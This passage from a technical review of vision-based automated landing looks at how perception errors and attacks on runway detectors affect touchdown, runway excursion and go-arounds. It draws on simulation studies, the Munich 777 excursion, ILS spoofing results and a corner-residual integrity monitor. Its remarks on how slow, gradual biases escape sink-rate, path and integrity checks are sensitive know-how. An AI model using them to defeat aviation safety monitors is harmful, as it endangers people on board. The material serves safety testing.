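The limits on position are very wide. At the threshold, the two-degree limit, measured from a point 3,048 metres away, allows an aircraft to be 106 metres to either side of the centreline. The height band allows an aircraft to be as low as 5 metres about 125 metres short of the threshold. From there, a three-degree path without a flare would reach the ground about 30 metres before the runway. If the error in a false position estimate grew to 10 metres over ten seconds, the aircraft would need to move sideways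 at no more than about one metre per second to follow it, so it could meet all five requirements and still end up 10 metres off the centreline.

#### Tolerable noise and actual error

The tests, all run without wind, used Breach, a falsification tool that searches for conditions under which a system breaks its requirements. The simulator placed the aircraft on the glide path 2,000 metres out so that it could settle, and the tests covered only the last 800 metres.

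The first series bypassed the camera and gave the controller the aircraft's true state, with noise added to one quantity at a time. The team increased the noise until Breach found a violation, then compared these noise limits with the vision system's errors.

| Quantity | Mean vision error (standard deviation) | Largest noise without a violation | Requirement at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral position | 0.28 m (0.42 m) | ±6.5 m | sideways speed |
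| Distance to threshold | 4.4 m (6.2 m) | ±15% of the distance | descent rate |
| Height, vision only | 0.69 m (1.07 m) | ±16% of the height | descent rate |
| Roll | 0.07° (0.02°) | ±2° | sideways speed |
| Yaw | 0.04° (0.06°) | ±2.5° | sideways speed |
| Pitch | 0.06° (0.09°) | ±6° | descent rate |

Shoouri and colleagues conclude that the vision errors lie within the limits. The aircraft met all the requirements with and without the barometer when it started on the glide path with the camera in the loop.

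The margin is large for lateral position, but for distance and height it shrinks during the approach because those limits are percentages. At a height of 5 metres, the tolerable height error is 0.8 metres, barely more than the vision system's average height error. At 30 metres from the threshold, the tolerable range error is 4.5 metres, about equal to the average range error. An average over the whole approach does not show how large the errors were at those moments.

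Breach also made only five attempts at each noise level. If 30% of noise sequences of a given size broke a requirement and the attempts were random, all five would pass 17% of the time. Because the noise affected one quantity at a time, the limits do not cover an attack that shifts the runway corners and so changes several estimates at once. The 6.5-metre limit on lateral noise is not a safe limit for a lateral bias, because it reflects the sideways speed that the noise caused, and a slow bias causes much less.

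#### Starting off the glide path

The second series started the aircraft from a grid of 441 positions, offset from the ideal path by up to 10 metres left, right, up and down. When it used its true state, the aircraft met the requirements from up to 6 metres to one side and 7 metres to the other, and from up to 9 metres vertically in one direction and 8 metres in the other. With the camera in the loop, these limits shrank to 4 and 6 metres sideways and 7 and 6 metres vertically, making the acceptable area about two-fifths smaller.

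Its edge also became ragged, with successful and failed approaches starting next to each other, because the vision errors were hard to predict. Large sideways offsets mostly caused the aircraft to exceed the limit on sideways speed, while large vertical offsets mostly caused it to exceed the limit on descent rate.

In some of the failed approaches, the vision system stopped giving usable estimates, usually when the aircraft oscillated so severely that the runway left the picture. A set of stored images taken near the glide path would not contain this failure, because the aircraft's own response to the errors caused it. The failure also suggests that an attack could do more than shift the path. A false estimate that provoked a strong enough correction could put the runway out of the picture, even if the attack never hid it.

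Shoouri and colleagues did not test a deliberate attack, and their simulated approaches end before the flare. They plan to compare the estimated position with the true one during each simulated flight to find out whether a failure began in perception or in control. An attack study would also need a record of both positions.

### The Illinois testing framework

Li and colleagues at the University of Illinois worked out which lighting would keep their aircraft inside the shrinking boxes around the glide path. Their method is relevant to attacks because it does not assume that errors are random.

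It rests on what they call a perception contract. For each state $x$ of the aircraft, the contract gives a set $M(x)$ of estimates that the perception software may produce. The contract has to meet two conditions. The software's actual output must lie in the set,

$$o(x, e) \in M(x)$$

for every environment $e$ under consideration, and the aircraft must stay inside its boxes whichever estimates from the set it receives. The second condition covers the worst sequence of permitted estimates, including a steady bias.

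The perception software was the working code of a prototype, which used a network to find keypoints on the runway, followed by a perspective-n-point solver. The team sampled it at 40,000 combinations of aircraft state, brightness and sun angle, and fitted the contract to the results. When the errors it permitted could take the aircraft out of its boxes, the algorithm discarded the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fitted a new, tighter contract. After 12 rounds, the analysis showed that an aircraft obeying the contract would stay inside its boxes.

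Conditions were generally unsafe at very low and very high brightness, and also in a patch close to normal brightness, where glare from the sun washed out the keypoints. At lower brightness, the same sun angles helped because the sun made up for the weak general light. A tester who varied brightness and sun angle one at a time might have missed both effects.

For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm found no safe answer and returned a counterexample, a combination of positions and lighting from which it predicted the approach would fail. All 30 simulated approaches from that combination failed. A separate study tested a racing drone in varying fog and light. The drone met its requirement in all 20 flights under the conditions marked as safe and violated it in 19 of 20 flights outside them.

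The first condition of the contract holds only statistically. The target was for 90% of estimates to lie within the permitted set, and 92.4% of the samples did. In the 30 approaches flown under lighting marked as safe, the share was 98.6%, so an average approach of 1,000 estimates would still have about 14 outside the set. One aircraft strayed beyond the region the analysis had predicted, though it stayed inside its boxes.

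An attacker could make the exceptions much more common. Li and colleagues fitted the contract to ordinary images and acknowledge that it may not hold if the images in service differ from the sampled ones. The second condition would still be useful because it defines how wrong the estimates can be before the aircraft is at risk. Testers could apply an attack and measure how often and for how long the estimates leave the set.

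The simulated aircraft flew at only 10 metres per second, so it had nearly four minutes to cover the 2,300 metres to the touchdown area. An airliner would need about 33 seconds, so these results are little evidence of how quickly a faster aircraft could recover. *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (Yixuan Jia, 2023), a thesis by one of the co-authors, describes a similar testing framework, in which a convolutional network estimates the pose and end-to-end simulations help establish the safe operating conditions.

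### What the simulator has to get right

A network trained on simulated images can do well in the same simulator simply because the test images resemble its training images. The Michigan system's training images, reference images and test flights all came from X-Plane, so the software was matching a rendered runway with an earlier rendering of the same runway. On a real approach, tyre marks, repairs and wet patches would make the match worse. The reference images also came from the ideal path, so an attack that pushed the aircraft to one side might weaken the matching further.

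Texture is especially important for an attack placed in the scene. At a range of 300 metres, one camera pixel covers 15 centimetres across the runway. If the simulator stores the ground as an image at half a metre per pixel, the runway looks smoother than a real one. A sharply drawn pattern then stands out more than it would on worn asphalt, and the test may overstate its effect.

Light affects how both the runway and the pattern appear to the camera. The Illinois results show that glare alone can make keypoint detection fail, so testing an attack only at noon under a clear sky covers just one of many conditions. Printers and paints also reproduce fewer colours than a screen, and the colour that reaches the camera changes with the sun's height, the viewing angle and moisture. A pattern loaded into a simulator as an image file keeps its exact colours unless the tester degrades them. The stop-sign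 researchers avoided this problem by using detection rates measured on real printed signs, but they lost the link between each simulated view and the network's response.

Real cameras also blur the image, add noise and adjust their exposure. If the aircraft yaws at two degrees per second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the scene smears by about 0.7 pixels at a focal length of 2,000 pixels. That blur is hardly noticeable on a runway edge but could defeat an attack that depends on differences between neighbouring pixels. Automatic exposure can help an attack, since a bright object near the threshold may darken the rest of the runway in the image.

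A simulator can accidentally leave out the delay between image and control response if it pauses while the network processes each image. In flight, an aircraft moving at 70 metres per second covers 14 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. The software can easily correct the position error if the image's age is known, but the late response can still make the aircraft overshoot. A test without delay may therefore miss the kind of oscillation that took the runway out of view in the Michigan study.

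The flight model needs to include ground effect. Within about a wingspan of the surface, a wing produces less drag and somewhat more lift at the same angle, so the aircraft tends to float. Floating for two extra seconds at 70 metres per second moves the touchdown point 140 metres down the runway. An attack on the height estimate that changed the start of the flare would act in this phase, and a model without ground effect would misplace the touchdown even with perfect images.

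### Measuring how real the images are

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to quantify part of this problem in *PASS*. PASS is a simulation system that produces images, motion-sensor data and exact aircraft positions for developing landing navigation and integrity monitors. It is meant for work towards Category III approaches, the class for the poorest visibility. Two simulated forward-facing cameras, one metre apart, capture detailed models of real airports. The user can vary the time of day, the weather, the runway's appearance and objects, such as birds, that partly hide it.

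PASS can also introduce faults. The user can shift the stored runway coordinates without moving the runway in the picture, or give the software the wrong camera calibration. Because the true pose is available, PASS can calculate where each runway corner should appear and compare that position with the detected one. An attack study could use the signed error between the two directly.

Sim-to-Real Scene Trustworthiness (SRST) measures realism by comparing the simulated images with 469 real ones from the LARD collection and YouTube approach videos. The aircraft's position is known for few of the real images, so the team could not render matching views. Instead, they sorted both sets into coastal, desert, mountain and urban airports and checked whether each simulated image resembles real images of the same airport type.

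To compute SRST, a general-purpose vision network, DINOv2, reduces each image to 384 numbers that describe the whole scene. The UMAP algorithm then places the images on a flat map, with similar ones close together, using separate maps for the middle and low parts of the approach. A simulated desert image, for example, is compared with every pair of one real desert image and one real coastal image. Desert beats coastal if the real desert image is nearer to the simulated one in more than half of the pairs. A simulated image passes if its own category beats at least two of the other three, and SRST is the share of simulated images that pass.

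In five selected runs of the mapping algorithm, which is partly random, between 90.1% and 94.8% of the 404 simulated images passed. An image passed if its own category ranked among the top two of four, a lenient test that a random ranking would pass half the time. In four of the five runs, only 20 of the 41 coastal images from the middle of the approach passed, which is no better than chance.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between coastal and urban scenes, since many coastal airports have buildings around them. When they merged the two categories and required a win over both remaining categories, the average over 50 runs was 98.1%. They scored only 307 of the 404 images in that test, partly because they left out 61 that showed a mixture of desert and coast. They say that SRST is neither a universal measure of realism nor a safety threshold.

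SRST provides almost no evidence of whether a simulator reproduces attacks realistically, because it describes the scene as a whole. An image can resemble a desert airport even if the runway's texture is wrong, and the score need not change with the colour of a printed pattern or the blur of a real lens. SRST also doesn't involve a runway detector, so two images could receive the same score even if the detector locates the corners correctly in one and is 10 pixels off in the other. A more relevant test would be to film a physical pattern from known positions, render the same views and compare the detector's signed errors in the two sets. Zhu and colleagues note that running the same task on real and simulated images gives more direct evidence, though it needs a particular system to test.

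PASS is also an open-loop system, which calculates the flight path first and then renders the images along it. Zhu and colleagues ran two existing programs on the last 15 to 30 seconds of approaches to three airports, supplying the correct starting state each time. Over 30 seconds, the average final error ranged from 3 to 40 metres, depending on the program and the airport. In flight, an autopilot would have steered using the programs' inaccurate output. The current version of PASS mainly covers straight approaches on the planned path, and the team lists deviations from the path, touchdown and the ground roll as future work.

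### No attack has yet been flown to a runway

No published experiment appears to carry an attack on a runway detector through a fixed-wing approach to touchdown. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest work covers different parts of the chain:

| Study | Vehicle | Attack or disturbance | Does perception steer? | End of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* | taxiing aircraft | harmful image changes found by search | yes | on the ground |
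| Boloor and colleagues | car | lines painted on the road | yes | on the road |
| Shoouri and colleagues | light twin-engined aircraft | noise and starting offsets | yes | 15 feet above the runway |
| Li and colleagues | slow fixed-wing aircraft | natural light | yes | touchdown area |
| Zhu and colleagues | fixed-wing aircraft | weather, light and faults | no | before touchdown |

Research on landing outcomes is at an early stage, even without an attacker. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) retrains a perception network based on whether simulated landings succeed or fail, and claims to be the first to optimise a landing network in this way. Its aircraft land vertically, so there is no runway to follow and no roll-out.

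Researchers could run the missing experiment in X-Plane, an existing flight simulator. The Michigan prototype has already flown by camera in X-Plane, and other researchers have used it to simulate false radio landing signals that led to an off-centre touchdown. Simulating an attack on camera guidance would need an attack pattern in the scene, wind, a flare and a landing requirement much tighter than 106 metres to either side.

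## Touchdown dispersion and runway excursion

Touchdown dispersion is the spread of landing points along and across the runway over many simulated runs of the same approach with different wind, aircraft weight and lighting. An attack can shift all the landing points, spread them more widely, or move a few far to one side and leave the rest unchanged. A runway excursion occurs when the aircraft leaves the side or end of the runway surface, and it can begin at touchdown or many seconds later.

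### What to record

The landing point has two coordinates, the distance from the threshold along the runway and the distance from the centreline across it. The second needs a sign to show on which side the aircraft landed. For the risk of leaving the runway, the outermost wheel matters more than the nose. If the runway has width $W$, the aircraft's centre is a distance $y$ from the centreline and its outermost tyre reaches a distance $g$ from that centre, the wheel clearance is

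$$c = \frac{W}{2} - |y| - g$$

On a single-aisle airliner, $g$ is about 4 metres. If the aircraft lands 10 metres off the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway, its outermost tyre is therefore 8.5 metres from the edge.

The simulator should record sink rate, forward speed, heading and bank at contact as well as position, because an aircraft can land badly even in the right place. If a false height estimate suppresses the flare, an airliner hits the runway at about its normal descent rate of 3.7 metres per second. Heading matters mainly relative to the direction of travel. If the two differ by two degrees at 70 metres per second, the tyres scrub sideways at 2.4 metres per second. With too much bank, a wingtip or engine can hit the ground before the wheels.

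Testers should record each run until the aircraft stops. The smallest distance between the wheels and the runway edge during the roll-out shows how close the aircraft came to leaving the side of the runway, and the stopping point shows how much length remained. An approach that ends in a go-around has no touchdown point, so testers have to count it separately. Otherwise, an attack that turns the worst-affected approaches into go-arounds could appear to produce better landings than a weaker attack.

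### Limits on the landing point

The European rules in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) and the American guidance in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026) set the same limits for automatic landing. On a 45-metre-wide runway, the aircraft should touch down between 60 and 823 metres from the threshold, with its outboard landing gear no more than 21 metres from the centreline. Under ordinary variations in wind, weight and equipment, the chance of breaking any one limit should be at most one in a million. When the tester fixes one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, at its worst value, EASA generally accepts a chance of one in 100,000 and moves the far limit to 914 metres.

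Under the lateral limit, an airliner whose outermost tyre is 4 metres from its centre can be up to 17 metres off the centreline. The requirement in the Michigan study allowed 106 metres at the threshold. Both regulators wrote their limits for ordinary errors and equipment faults in radio and satellite guidance, but an attack study can use the same limits to score where the aircraft lands.

### The same average miss, different risks

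Suppose wind and other ordinary disturbances give the lateral touchdown position a standard deviation of 2 metres. Attack A moves every touchdown 8 metres left. Attack B has no effect on 60% of approaches and moves the touchdown 20 metres left on the other 40%. Both shift the average touchdown by 8 metres. On a 45-metre runway, the aircraft's outermost wheel is past the runway edge when the aircraft's centre is more than 18.5 metres from the centreline.

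| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 8 m | 8 m |
| Standard deviation | 2 m | 10 m |
| Chance of breaking the 21-metre limit | about 3 in a million | 37% |
| Chance that a wheel lands off the runway | about 1 in 13 million | 31% |

The mean does not show the difference at all. The standard deviation shows that there is a difference, but not how likely a wheel is to land off the runway. A bell curve fitted to Attack B's mean and standard deviation would give an estimated chance of 15%, half the true value, because the landings fall into two groups and a bell curve has only one peak. Testers therefore need to report the share of landings beyond each limit as well as the mean and standard deviation.

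Attack A's tiny probabilities are also uncertain because they depend on the shape of the bell curve more than four standard deviations from its centre, where a few thousand simulated landings would provide almost no data. Even 1,000 landings without an excursion are consistent with a true excursion rate of 0.3%.

Testers should also report the mean and spread of the differences in landing point between each attacked flight and the unattacked flight with the same random seed. Under Attack B, most of these differences would be close to either zero or 20 metres, even if gusty wind made the two groups overlap in the raw landing points.

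The pairs also help show which excursions the attack caused. For example, out of 1,000 pairs, 32 might have an excursion only in the attacked flight, two only in the clean flight, and eight in both. The attacked flights would then include 40 excursions, but eight of those would have happened without the attack, and the attack would also have prevented two others.

Touchdown dispersion along the runway reduces the distance available for stopping. EASA's method for calculating the landing distance starts from the mean touchdown distance plus three standard deviations. With a mean of 400 metres and a standard deviation of 60 metres, this gives 580 metres. If an attack doubled the standard deviation without moving the mean, the result would be 760 metres.

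### From touchdown to a stop

An airliner touches down at close to its approach speed and still needs steering for another kilometre or more. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) defines an automatic landing system to include the means of control during the roll-out.

Suppose an aircraft touches down 10 metres left of the centreline and travels one degree away from it. Its outermost tyre is 14 metres from the centreline, well inside the limit of 21. But at 70 metres per second the aircraft drifts sideways at 1.2 metres per second, so without a correction the tyre reaches the runway edge after seven seconds, about 490 metres farther on. Under a separate FAA criterion for the rollout, the outboard tyres should stay within 21 metres of the centreline until the aircraft reaches a safe taxi speed.

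A false position estimate can continue to steer the aircraft on the ground. The estimate may also change at touchdown, because the runway's near corners are by then behind the aircraft and a camera system has to rely on other features, such as the centreline and the edges. An attack might therefore start or stop working once the aircraft is on the ground. The controls change too, because the rudder loses its effect as the aircraft slows and the nose wheel has to take over.

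The aircraft can also run off the far end of the runway. Braking from 70 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared takes 1,225 metres, so an aircraft that touches down 800 metres past the threshold stops about 2,025 metres past it. If a wet surface reduces the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 1,633 metres to stop and runs off the end of a 2,400-metre runway, even though it touched down inside the limits.

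Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described a side excursion of this kind at Munich in November 2011. A Boeing 777 with 162 people on board was landing automatically when an aircraft taking off ahead of it disturbed the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway centreline. During the flare, the 777 banked up to 3.5 degrees to the left. Its left main wheels touched down about 420 metres past the threshold, well within the two lengthwise limits.

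The autopilot was still engaged, and it steers by the same beam after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the left side of the runway about 520 metres after touching down, at 123 knots (63 metres per second). It rolled through the grass for about 400 metres, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt. The interference was accidental, but a simulated attack could have the same result. A test that stopped at first wheel contact would miss the excursion and record an ordinary touchdown distance and a small bank angle.

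### False radio guidance flown to touchdown

The closest published equivalent to an attack on a camera-guided landing used false radio guidance. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) disturbed the ILS readings of a simulated aircraft in X-Plane and recorded where it touched down under automatic landing.

The aircraft approached a medium-sized American airport. X-Plane passed the aircraft's position to a separate computer, which calculated the false deviation and changed the cockpit instruments to match. The autopilot steered by those instruments in a closed loop. The disturbance started as the aircraft joined the final approach, before it had lined up with the runway. Sathaye and colleagues saw no abrupt change in the readings.

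They tested lateral offsets of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 degrees to each side, with five automatic landings for each.

| False lateral offset | Touchdown left of the centreline | Touchdown right of the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 17.9 m | 17.3 m |
| 1.0° | 33.9 m | 35.2 m |
| 1.5° | 51.7 m | 52.1 m |

With no offset, the aircraft touched down on the centreline. On a 45-metre runway, the smallest offset would leave an airliner whose outermost tyre is 4 metres from its centre with that tyre only 0.6 to 1.2 metres from the runway edge, which breaks the 21-metre limit on the tyre's distance from the centreline. The larger offsets would put the whole aircraft on the grass.

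The displacement is almost proportional to the angle, and all six distances fit a false path that meets the centreline about 2,000 metres beyond the touchdown point. On such a path, a half-degree error puts the aircraft 70 metres to the side of the centreline at 6,000 metres from touchdown, and 18 metres to the side at touchdown. A camera error that stays constant in metres would produce a path parallel to the centreline.

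Sathaye and colleagues also tested false glide path angles between 2.8 and 3.3 degrees, with five landings at each angle. A path of 2.9 degrees instead of 3 made the aircraft land almost 800 metres beyond the touchdown zone. The angle alone cannot explain this shift, because tilting the path by 0.1 degrees about an aiming point 305 metres past the threshold changes the height at the threshold by only half a metre, which corresponds to about 10 metres along the runway. The position of the false path or the response of X-Plane's automatic landing function presumably caused most of the rest.

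#### How much the landings prove

Five landings per offset are enough to show a large average shift but not to estimate a small excursion probability. The paper gives one touchdown distance for each lateral offset, without a standard deviation, and describes no variation in wind or aircraft weight. Even if all five landings at an offset ended off the runway, the true excursion rate could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

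No pilot intervened in these automatic landings. Sathaye and colleagues separately sent their simulator files to a licensed pilot, mainly to find out whether any other cockpit indicator would raise suspicion. According to their conference slides, a certified pilot flew the approach with and without the false guidance. Neither the paper nor the slides report what the pilot noticed.

According to Ars Technica's *The radio navigation planes use to land safely is insecure*, the researchers and a pilot and security expert they consulted all said that such an attack would be unlikely to cause a crash in most cases. Faults in the landing system are a known hazard, and experienced pilots train for them. The slides also say that pilots can fall back on other systems if they detect the attack in time. The paper's warning of an undetected landing off the runway therefore applies mainly to poor visibility,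 when the crew may not see the runway until the aircraft is very low.

Sathaye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use a real aircraft, which would have shown the effects of its construction, antenna placement and cockpit display sensitivity. They were also seeking approval to study how commercial pilots respond.

For camera guidance, the study supports only the claim that an automatic landing can follow a position error to the ground if the error lasts until touchdown, as the simple model of a steady bias predicts. It provides no evidence that a pattern on the runway could sustain such an error. In the study, the computer adjusted the false radio deviation to the aircraft's position throughout the approach, whereas a painted pattern is fixed and its effect changes with the view.

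### TaxiNet and the difference between drifting and leaving the runway

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. It only taxis, but keeping to the centreline is also the main task of the landing roll-out. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested it in X-Plane with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions and checks each run against a stated requirement.

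A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started the aircraft farther away, so in those the team required it to be within 1.5 metres after ten seconds and to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

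The starting point varied by up to 8 metres to either side and 2,000 metres along the runway, and the heading by up to 30 degrees. The time of day ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, with six cloud types and different amounts of rain. Boeing did not initially tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know which conditions those images lacked.

In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, the aircraft guided by TaxiNet met the centreline requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. In the remaining 35.7%, it broke the requirement but stayed on the runway. Counting every broken requirement as an excursion would therefore overstate the excursion rate by a factor of about five.

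#### Finding the causes

Fremont and colleagues plotted the results against each condition and found that TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also failed where another runway crosses the test runway, about 1,450 metres along, because the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings. Runs that started near the crossing typically ended with the aircraft far off the runway.

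TaxiNet's performance also fluctuated on cloudless afternoons, even though the runway was bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared.

In reruns of the failures, the controller received the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. It met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all of those failures.

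#### What retraining changed

The team trained new networks on the same number of images as the original.

| Network | Met the centreline requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random, varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

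The second and third rows have nearly the same score for following the centreline, but their excursion rates differ by a factor of more than six. If each network drove about 4,000 runs, those two had roughly 156 and 24 excursions, a gap far too large to be chance. The last two networks would have about 24 and 20, too close to show that one is safer.

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. With the extra images of the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several metres and performed worse on the rest of the runway. The researchers also tried keeping the varied training set and adding 20% more images, all from the crossing. This lowered the share of runs that met the requirement from 82% to 73%, whereas adding the same number of general images raised it to 85%.

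Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but that TaxiNet is a simple prototype not meant for service. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) distinguishes a similar taxiing system's function, following the centreline, from its safety objective, not leaving the side of the runway. Its illustrative target is one side excursion per million taxi operations. The best retrained network's 0.5% is 5,000 times higher, but it is not an estimate of the rate in service because the tests deliberately included difficult starting positions.

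#### Natural failures and attacks

All of these failures had natural causes. Fremont and colleagues stress that dim light, shadows and runway crossings could easily occur in the real world, and contrast them with attacks that alter individual pixels. How often natural failures occur depends on the weather and the time of day. An attacker can choose when and where to act, so an excursion rate under attack applies only to approaches where the attack is present.

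The researchers originally included something resembling a physical attack, a simulated tyre mark superimposed on the runway. They varied its position and appearance, but removed it from the tests after finding that its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary tyre marks. It is weak evidence about deliberate patterns, because nobody had designed the mark to mislead the network, and the search for harmful lines on a simulated road showed that their exact arrangement matters.

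Because such a system can leave the runway without being attacked, any attack test on it also needs clean twins, which repeat each run without the attack. In 4,000 attacked runs under the same random conditions, the original TaxiNet would leave the runway about 364 times even if the attack had no effect.

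## Go-around triggers and integrity monitors

If the crew or the autopilot notices the problem early enough during an attacked approach, the aircraft can climb away and make another approach instead of landing. Whether they notice depends on which checks the aircraft has and whether the attack changes anything those checks measure.

### What can end an approach

Airlines set limits on how far an approach may stray before the crew has to abandon it. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Stabilized Approach* (2000), an approach counts as stabilised only if it meets all of these conditions:

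- The aircraft is on the correct flight path and needs only small changes of heading and pitch to stay there.
- Its speed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it.
- It descends at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, or 5.1 metres per second.
- The flaps and landing gear are in the landing position, with engine power to match.
- The crew has finished its briefings and checklists.

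On an instrument landing system approach, the aircraft also has to stay within one dot of both beams on the cockpit display. For the lateral beam, one dot is roughly 50 metres at the threshold. The aircraft should meet the conditions by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. If it breaks one of them for more than a brief period below that height, the crew should go around immediately. On a three-degree path at 70 metres per second, the aircraft passes those heights about 79 and 37 seconds before the threshold.

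The foundation's task force found that unstabilised approaches were a causal factor in 66% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. Crews sometimes continue such approaches because they are too confident of a quick recovery.

A camera-guided aircraft would also need to go around if the camera loses the runway for longer than the filter is allowed to coast, if the camera disagrees with another sensor, or if the integrity monitor raises a lasting alarm. The pilot can abandon the landing at any time.

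The software can only apply the path limit to the estimated position, which stays close to the centreline under a steady bias. A simulator also has the true position, and a tester who applies the limit to it by mistake will end approaches that a real aircraft would continue. The simulation should use the estimated position for triggers and the true position only for the final score.

| Trigger | Attack hides the runway | Attack slowly shifts the estimate 10 m sideways |
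|---|---|---|
| Runway missing for too long | yes | no |
| Deviation from the path | unlikely before the track drops | no, the estimated deviation stays small |
| Sink rate or speed | no | no |
| Disagreement between sensors | no camera estimate to compare | only if another sensor measures lateral position |
| Integrity monitor | no corners to test | only if the corners stop fitting the runway's shape |
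| Pilot | responds to the warning | may see the offset in clear weather |

Sudden errors are easier to catch than gradual ones. In the earlier example, the height estimate suddenly became 5 metres too high, which raised the descent rate to about 5.5 metres per second. This exceeded the sink-rate limit, but only for about 0.8 seconds. If the same error builds up over ten seconds, the descent rate stays below about 4.2 metres per second, within the limit.

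A pilot who can see the runway has a good chance of noticing a lateral error. If the aircraft is 10 metres off the centreline, the runway appears to lean by about 8 degrees at 1,000 metres before the threshold and about 18 degrees at 300 metres. In fog, the pilot may not see the runway until the last few seconds.

### Four ways a simulated approach can end

A tester can sort every run into one of four outcomes:

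- **Safe landing:** the aircraft touches down within the limits for position, sink rate and attitude, and stays on the runway until it stops.
- **Unsafe landing:** it breaks one of those limits, leaves the runway or hits the ground before reaching it.
- **Timely go-around:** it climbs away with a safe margin above the ground and obstacles.
- **Late go-around:** it tries to climb away but touches the ground or loses that margin.

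The A320's first approach at Paris, which came within 6 feet of the ground, would count as a late go-around. Testers should also record where the aircraft was at its lowest point, because briefly touching the runway during a go-around may do little harm, while touching the grass beside it could cause an accident.

An aircraft keeps descending for a moment after a go-around begins. If it is sinking at 3.7 metres per second, takes two seconds to respond and then pulls up at 0.1 g, it loses about 14 metres before it starts to climb. If the filter coasts for two seconds before it drops the track, the aircraft loses another 7 metres. An attack that hides the runway therefore makes the go-around too late to avoid the ground only if it starts when the wheels are less than about 22 metres up, roughly six seconds before an aircraft that did not flare would touch down. If the attack starts any higher,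 the aircraft has room to go around and loses only its landing slot.

A designer could reduce even that risk by letting the aircraft finish the landing on its inertial sensors once it is very low. The accelerometer error in the earlier example, 0.01 metres per second squared, adds only 18 centimetres of position error in six seconds, although any error in the estimated speed would add to that.

An attack that misleads the detector gives the system no such warning, so the aircraft may land beside the runway without triggering a go-around. The following invented results show why a tester should report all four outcomes:

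| Outcome of 1,000 approaches | No attack | Runway hidden | Position shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landing | 985 | 300 | 880 |
| Unsafe landing | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Timely go-around | 15 | 680 | 25 |
| Late go-around | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Shifting the position causes 18 times as many unsafe landings as hiding the runway. But hiding the runway looks much worse if every approach that doesn't end in a safe landing counts as a failure, with 700 failures against 120. Ranking the attacks by detection rate would usually give the same wrong order.

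### What repeated go-arounds cost

A timely go-around is the right response to a bad approach, but it still does harm. The aircraft burns fuel, the crew has to fly a busy manoeuvre close to the ground, and air traffic control has to fit the aircraft back into the queue. If each new attempt takes 12 minutes, three of them use 36 minutes of fuel, more than the 30-minute final reserve that airliners normally have to keep. The crew would usually divert to another airport before then.

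If an attack caused a go-around on 70% of approaches, and each attempt were independent, an aircraft would have a 34% chance of failing to land three times in a row. The real chance could be much higher, because a pattern painted on the runway is still there on the next attempt, and it would also affect the next camera-guided aircraft. At an airport that can handle 30 approaches an hour, a 20% go-around rate leaves 24 landings, so the queue grows.

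Crews could avoid many of these go-arounds by switching to an instrument landing system or landing by eye. But an aircraft may be relying on the camera because it has neither option, for example when its pilot is incapacitated and the airport has no instrument landing system.

### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

The integrity monitor that Valentin and colleagues adapted from satellite navigation can detect some false positions. Satellite receivers use a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all their signals agree on one position. Runway corners also supply more measurements than the solver needs, so the same idea works for a camera:

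1. The network locates the four runway corners in the image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The solver finds the pose that best fits the corners, with less weight on the uncertain ones.
3. The software uses this pose and the surveyed runway coordinates to calculate where each corner should appear in the image. This step is called reprojection.
4. It compares the reprojected corners with those the network found. The differences are the residuals.
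5. If the residuals are too large for the predicted uncertainties, the monitor rejects the result.

With residuals $r_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the test uses the sum

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting the pose uses up six of them. If the corner errors follow the predicted bell curves, $s$ therefore has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold $T$ by chance is $e^{-T/2}$. A threshold of 18.4 gives one false alarm in 10,000 images.

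The printed algorithm reverses the decision by rejecting an image when the probability density of $s$ is high, which would throw out the best fits. The paper's text correctly describes a large $s$ as triggering the alarm.

Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 LARD images and tested them on 1,261 others. The network they used for the monitor located the corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels, and its predicted standard deviations were typically about one pixel. All their networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

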